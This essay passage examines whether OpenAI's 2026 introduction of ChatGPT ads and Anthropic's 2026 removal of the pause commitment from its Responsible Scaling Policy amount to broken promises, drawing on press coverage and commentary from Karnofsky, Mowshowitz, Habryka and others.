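Altman visited Harvard in May 2024 to accept an award from Xfund, a venture capital firm, according to Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024). During a talk there, someone asked whether OpenAI would ever consider an advertising business model. According to the website SmarterX, he answered, "I will disclose just as a personal bias that I hate ads." He thought ads had been important to the early internet, but that they "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service."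 He found the combination of ads and AI "sort of uniquely unsettling" and added, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us."

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for people using ChatGPT for free or on its $8-a-month plan. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), OpenAI said it would label the ads clearly and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. The paper concludes that the company "appears to have reversed course". Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) contrasts Altman's words with the ads in its headline. The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026) says, "Twenty months later, that last resort has arrived." That description is fair, since a last resort is something people may eventually have to use.

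When Altman called advertising a last resort, he ranked it below OpenAI's other options but left it possible, and he hedged even that ranking with "kind of". SmarterX calls his answer "unequivocal", but he was unequivocal only about disliking ads. B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reports that he had also told US legislators that OpenAI wouldn't rule out advertising, although he preferred subscriptions.

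People who read the remark before OpenAI had any ads seem to have understood it this way. In December 2024, when OpenAI's chief financial officer was discussing possible ads, eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (2024) described advertising as a step that Altman "would prefer to avoid unless absolutely necessary". This is better evidence of how people understood the remark at the time than headlines from 2026, whose writers already knew that OpenAI had introduced ads.

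Still, it's easy to see why some people heard a promise. "Hate" is a strong word, and Altman ran the company that would make the decision. He also gave a reason beyond his own tastes, which was that ads set a company's interests against its users'. That reason would apply whether or not the company needed the money, so a listener could assume he would keep acting on it. His position was much like that of Jacob, the student who listed his reasons for not enlisting but never gave his father his word. DT Next's *For whose sake*, an opinion piece, describes Altman as "sermonizing against advertising" in a Harvard church. Someone who preaches against a thing and then does it can be accused of hypocrisy even if he never promised not to do it.

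"Last resort" implies that OpenAI would try other ways of making money first, which people can check. It was already selling subscriptions, and the NYU Stern article cites internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. That makes advertising look fairly necessary. But Altman had already warmed to the idea. Search Engine Land quotes him as saying there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be "a net win to the user". People don't usually describe a last resort that way, so he had probably changed his mind, at least about some kinds of ads. His critics can reasonably ask what became of the conflict of interest he described at Harvard, but he didn't promise to keep ads out of chatbots.

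Some later accounts contain small errors that make the change look slightly worse. Tubefilter dates the Harvard talk to October 2024, which makes the interval five months shorter than it was. According to the NYU Stern article, Altman said he hated the mixture of ads and AI as "an aesthetic choice", but The Irish Times quotes him as saying this about ads in general, on another occasion.

### The commitment to pause

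Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that following this scheme implied that "we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or to delay releasing new ones, or both, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

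This has nearly everything a conditional promise needs, since Anthropic used the verb "commit", named acts it could perform alone, and stated a trigger. The main oddity is the word "implied", which makes the pause sound like something Anthropic had deduced from the rest of the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes similar wording from the company, in which the scheme "implicitly" requires a temporary pause in training.

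Anthropic's representatives were less tentative when they described the policy to others. The company told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, "Perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP is our commitment to pause," and added that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy's procedures. Hatfield-Dodds (2023), the Anthropic employee, wrote that he was delighted that the company had "formally committed" to it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards.

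The policy always had exceptions, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces how they grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note that this clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

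On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the general commitment to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The company kept its own existing protections, committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it says are not hard commitments. It would adopt stronger safeguards if its competitors did, or if it had a clear lead over them.

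Some news coverage overstated what Anthropic was giving up. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Time wrote that Anthropic had "committed to never train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance" that its safety measures were adequate. The original clause required the company to follow its own safety procedures, which is much easier than guaranteeing that they would work.

### The case for dropping it

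Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time the company's main reason, which was that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training AI models. He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", because Anthropic would probably lose its relevance without making the world any safer. He denied that this was "any kind of U-turn". He may be right if a U-turn means that Anthropic stopped caring about safety, but on pausing alone, the new policy is close to the opposite of the old one.

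Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had a further reason for it. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company concluded a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, because it had no realistic way to protect its models from state-backed thieves in time. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't crossed those thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he didn't want to keep relying on people to resist the pressure.

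This argument is serious because it would apply even if every competitor behaved well. Amodei's later "we would stop" gives Anthropic's leaders a similar reason not to recognize that the condition for stopping has been met. But Karnofsky's argument could equally support keeping the pause pledge and letting somebody else, such as an outside evaluator, decide when it applies.

In October 2026, Amodei defended the change. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had listed nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including that the new policy abandoned "unilateral commitments to slow or stop". According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei replied on X on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to the company. One was to delay the general release of its Mythos models, which it had in February, until June, when it had better safeguards against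 their use in cyberattacks. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei's position on the policy itself was that the company needed the flexibility.

The delay of Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety without having promised to. It has little bearing on whether the company was free to drop a promise it had made, since a company that makes voluntary sacrifices may still be bound by its promises. Amodei's list does give people a different basis for trust, which is Anthropic's record, now that they can no longer hold the company to a rule.

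Mowshowitz had described the situation in nearly those terms in April, writing, "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He said people could either trust the company's leaders to decide well or not. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom he quotes, objected that people need commitments precisely when circumstances become unfavourable. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy.

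Oliver Habryka took the less common position that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having promised it. These views are compatible, since someone who has promised two friends a lift at the same hour in different towns has to disappoint one of them and still owes that friend an apology. Williams and Freund, who put more weight on honesty, disliked the change at first but came to think that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping one that the company would not follow in practice.

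### Whether a revisable promise is a promise

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic could still have made a promise, even though only the recipient is supposed to be able to cancel one, because a right to change the terms in a stated way doesn't include a right to ignore them.

Suppose a bus company publishes a timetable and says it may issue a new one once its directors approve it. If the 8.15 doesn't run tomorrow, the people at the stop have a legitimate complaint, even though the company could have dropped that bus from the next timetable. They would have no complaint if the company had said only that it would run buses when it found it convenient. That promise would be illusory in the same way as the promise to sell a car "if I feel like it".

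Anthropic had promised, roughly, to pause unless it first changed its policy in the proper way. To change it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose an amendment, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the board. If Anthropic had trained a model beyond a threshold in 2025 without the required safeguards, and none of the exceptions had applied, it would clearly have broken its word.

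That promise affected what the company did while it lasted. Karnofsky believes that without something much like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and it helped that everyone knew the company had publicly said it would do this. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

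The power to amend weakens some promises much more than others. Passengers benefit from a timetable every day until it changes, but the commitment to pause was for one occasion, perhaps years away, when a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. If Anthropic could amend the policy the week before, outsiders would get some notice and an explanation, but no pause. The procedure also didn't require the agreement of anyone who wanted the pause, since the board only had to consult the trustees. Anthropic could have kept its flexibility and promised more by giving the trustees a veto, or by promising to delay any weakening until a year after announcing it.

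The reasons for an amendment also matter. The developer of the shopping centre had to judge his leases in good faith. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could replace a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing without disappointing anyone who had relied on the policy. Removing a commitment because it would be expensive to keep is harder to justify when listeners valued it as a sign that Anthropic would bear the expense. Mowshowitz notes that the first version of the policy set a higher bar for changes than Anthropic later applied.

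Anthropic had already written an exception for reckless competitors in 2024, and using it would have been consistent with the promise. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the exception, and concedes that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. But he feared that staff would be working from two incompatible plans in the meantime, and that other developers would learn that companies drop such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic would have been tempted to play down how much risk it was adding.

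Those are reasonable concerns, but the revision gave Anthropic more freedom than the exception did. The exception applied only if another developer had reached a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now cross one first. Some of the old obligations remain if the company proceeds with a high-risk model. Karnofsky says it will have to explain in a public report how it compares with its competitors and what it did to encourage regulation.

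### When the description is stronger than the document

Anthropic's supporters can say that anyone could read what the company had promised in its policy, including the parts about revising it. But the company's staff told some people more than the document said. Habryka says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy "binds them to a mast", and that they said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

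The economists' term "Odyssean guidance" comes from the same image of a person tied to a mast. Someone tied to a mast cannot free himself whenever he and his colleagues agree to, so the description implies a stronger commitment than a policy that the board can amend.

It matters whether an employee was describing the company's promise or adding to it. "The policy commits us to pause" describes a document, and although the description can be incomplete or misleading, a listener can check it. "You can hold us to this even if the board wants to change it" would be a new promise, and would bind Anthropic only if the speaker had the authority to make it. Most employees lack that authority, though Habryka says that some of those he spoke to were senior and had helped to draft the policy.

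Habryka's best-documented example is of the first kind. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After the policy was revised, Hubinger said he had meant only that it was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His original words allow that reading, but a reader who had just been rebuked for doubting that Anthropic would pause was unlikely to consider that the policy could be amended.

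Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks Hubinger's comment is a poor example but the complaint behind it is justified. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company's tone and many employees' statements gave "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new policy does. He called this poor judgement that "merits criticism", and included himself in that criticism. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression.

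The International Court of Justice would probably have given these descriptions some weight, since it read the French president's and ministers' statements together and noticed when they dropped a hedge. Anthropic's submission to the British government is the closest parallel, because in it the company itself, rather than an employee in conversation, described an unhedged commitment to pause. Unlike France, however, Anthropic had published a policy reserving a right to change its mind, and the submission referred readers to it. Under the contract lawyers' definition, a listener who knew that the policy could be revised would need a further assurance to be justified in thinking the pause was permanent.

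An official description can therefore bind a company more tightly than its document does if someone with authority says the company won't use its power to amend the document. The public record contains strong descriptions of the commitment but no such statement by Amodei or the board. Habryka's conversations may have come closer, and the evidence for them is better than in the dispute over advancing the frontier, because this time the company also used the language of commitment in what it published.

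On this evidence, Anthropic withdrew a conditional promise before it had to act on it. Saying it "broke its pause pledge" is too strong under the written terms, because nobody has shown that the company passed one of its thresholds without the required safeguards while the old policy was in force. People who heard from senior staff that Anthropic could not back out of its commitment have a stronger complaint, because the company let them rely on a firmer commitment than it was prepared to make.

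Mowshowitz's claim that only statements of intent remain also needs a small correction. If Anthropic let seven months pass without a risk report while its policy required one at least every six, it would have broken a commitment, and anyone could tell. When Thomas suggested the phrase "committed to under this policy", Mowshowitz and Habryka preferred "intending". Thomas's phrase suits the next risk report, which is due before the company is likely to change the rules. "Intending" is safer for anything Anthropic says it will do several years from now. On its website, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and lists four further versions that took effect between April and July 2026. Anyone who wants to hold the company to a particular sentence therefore needs to check that the current version still includes it.
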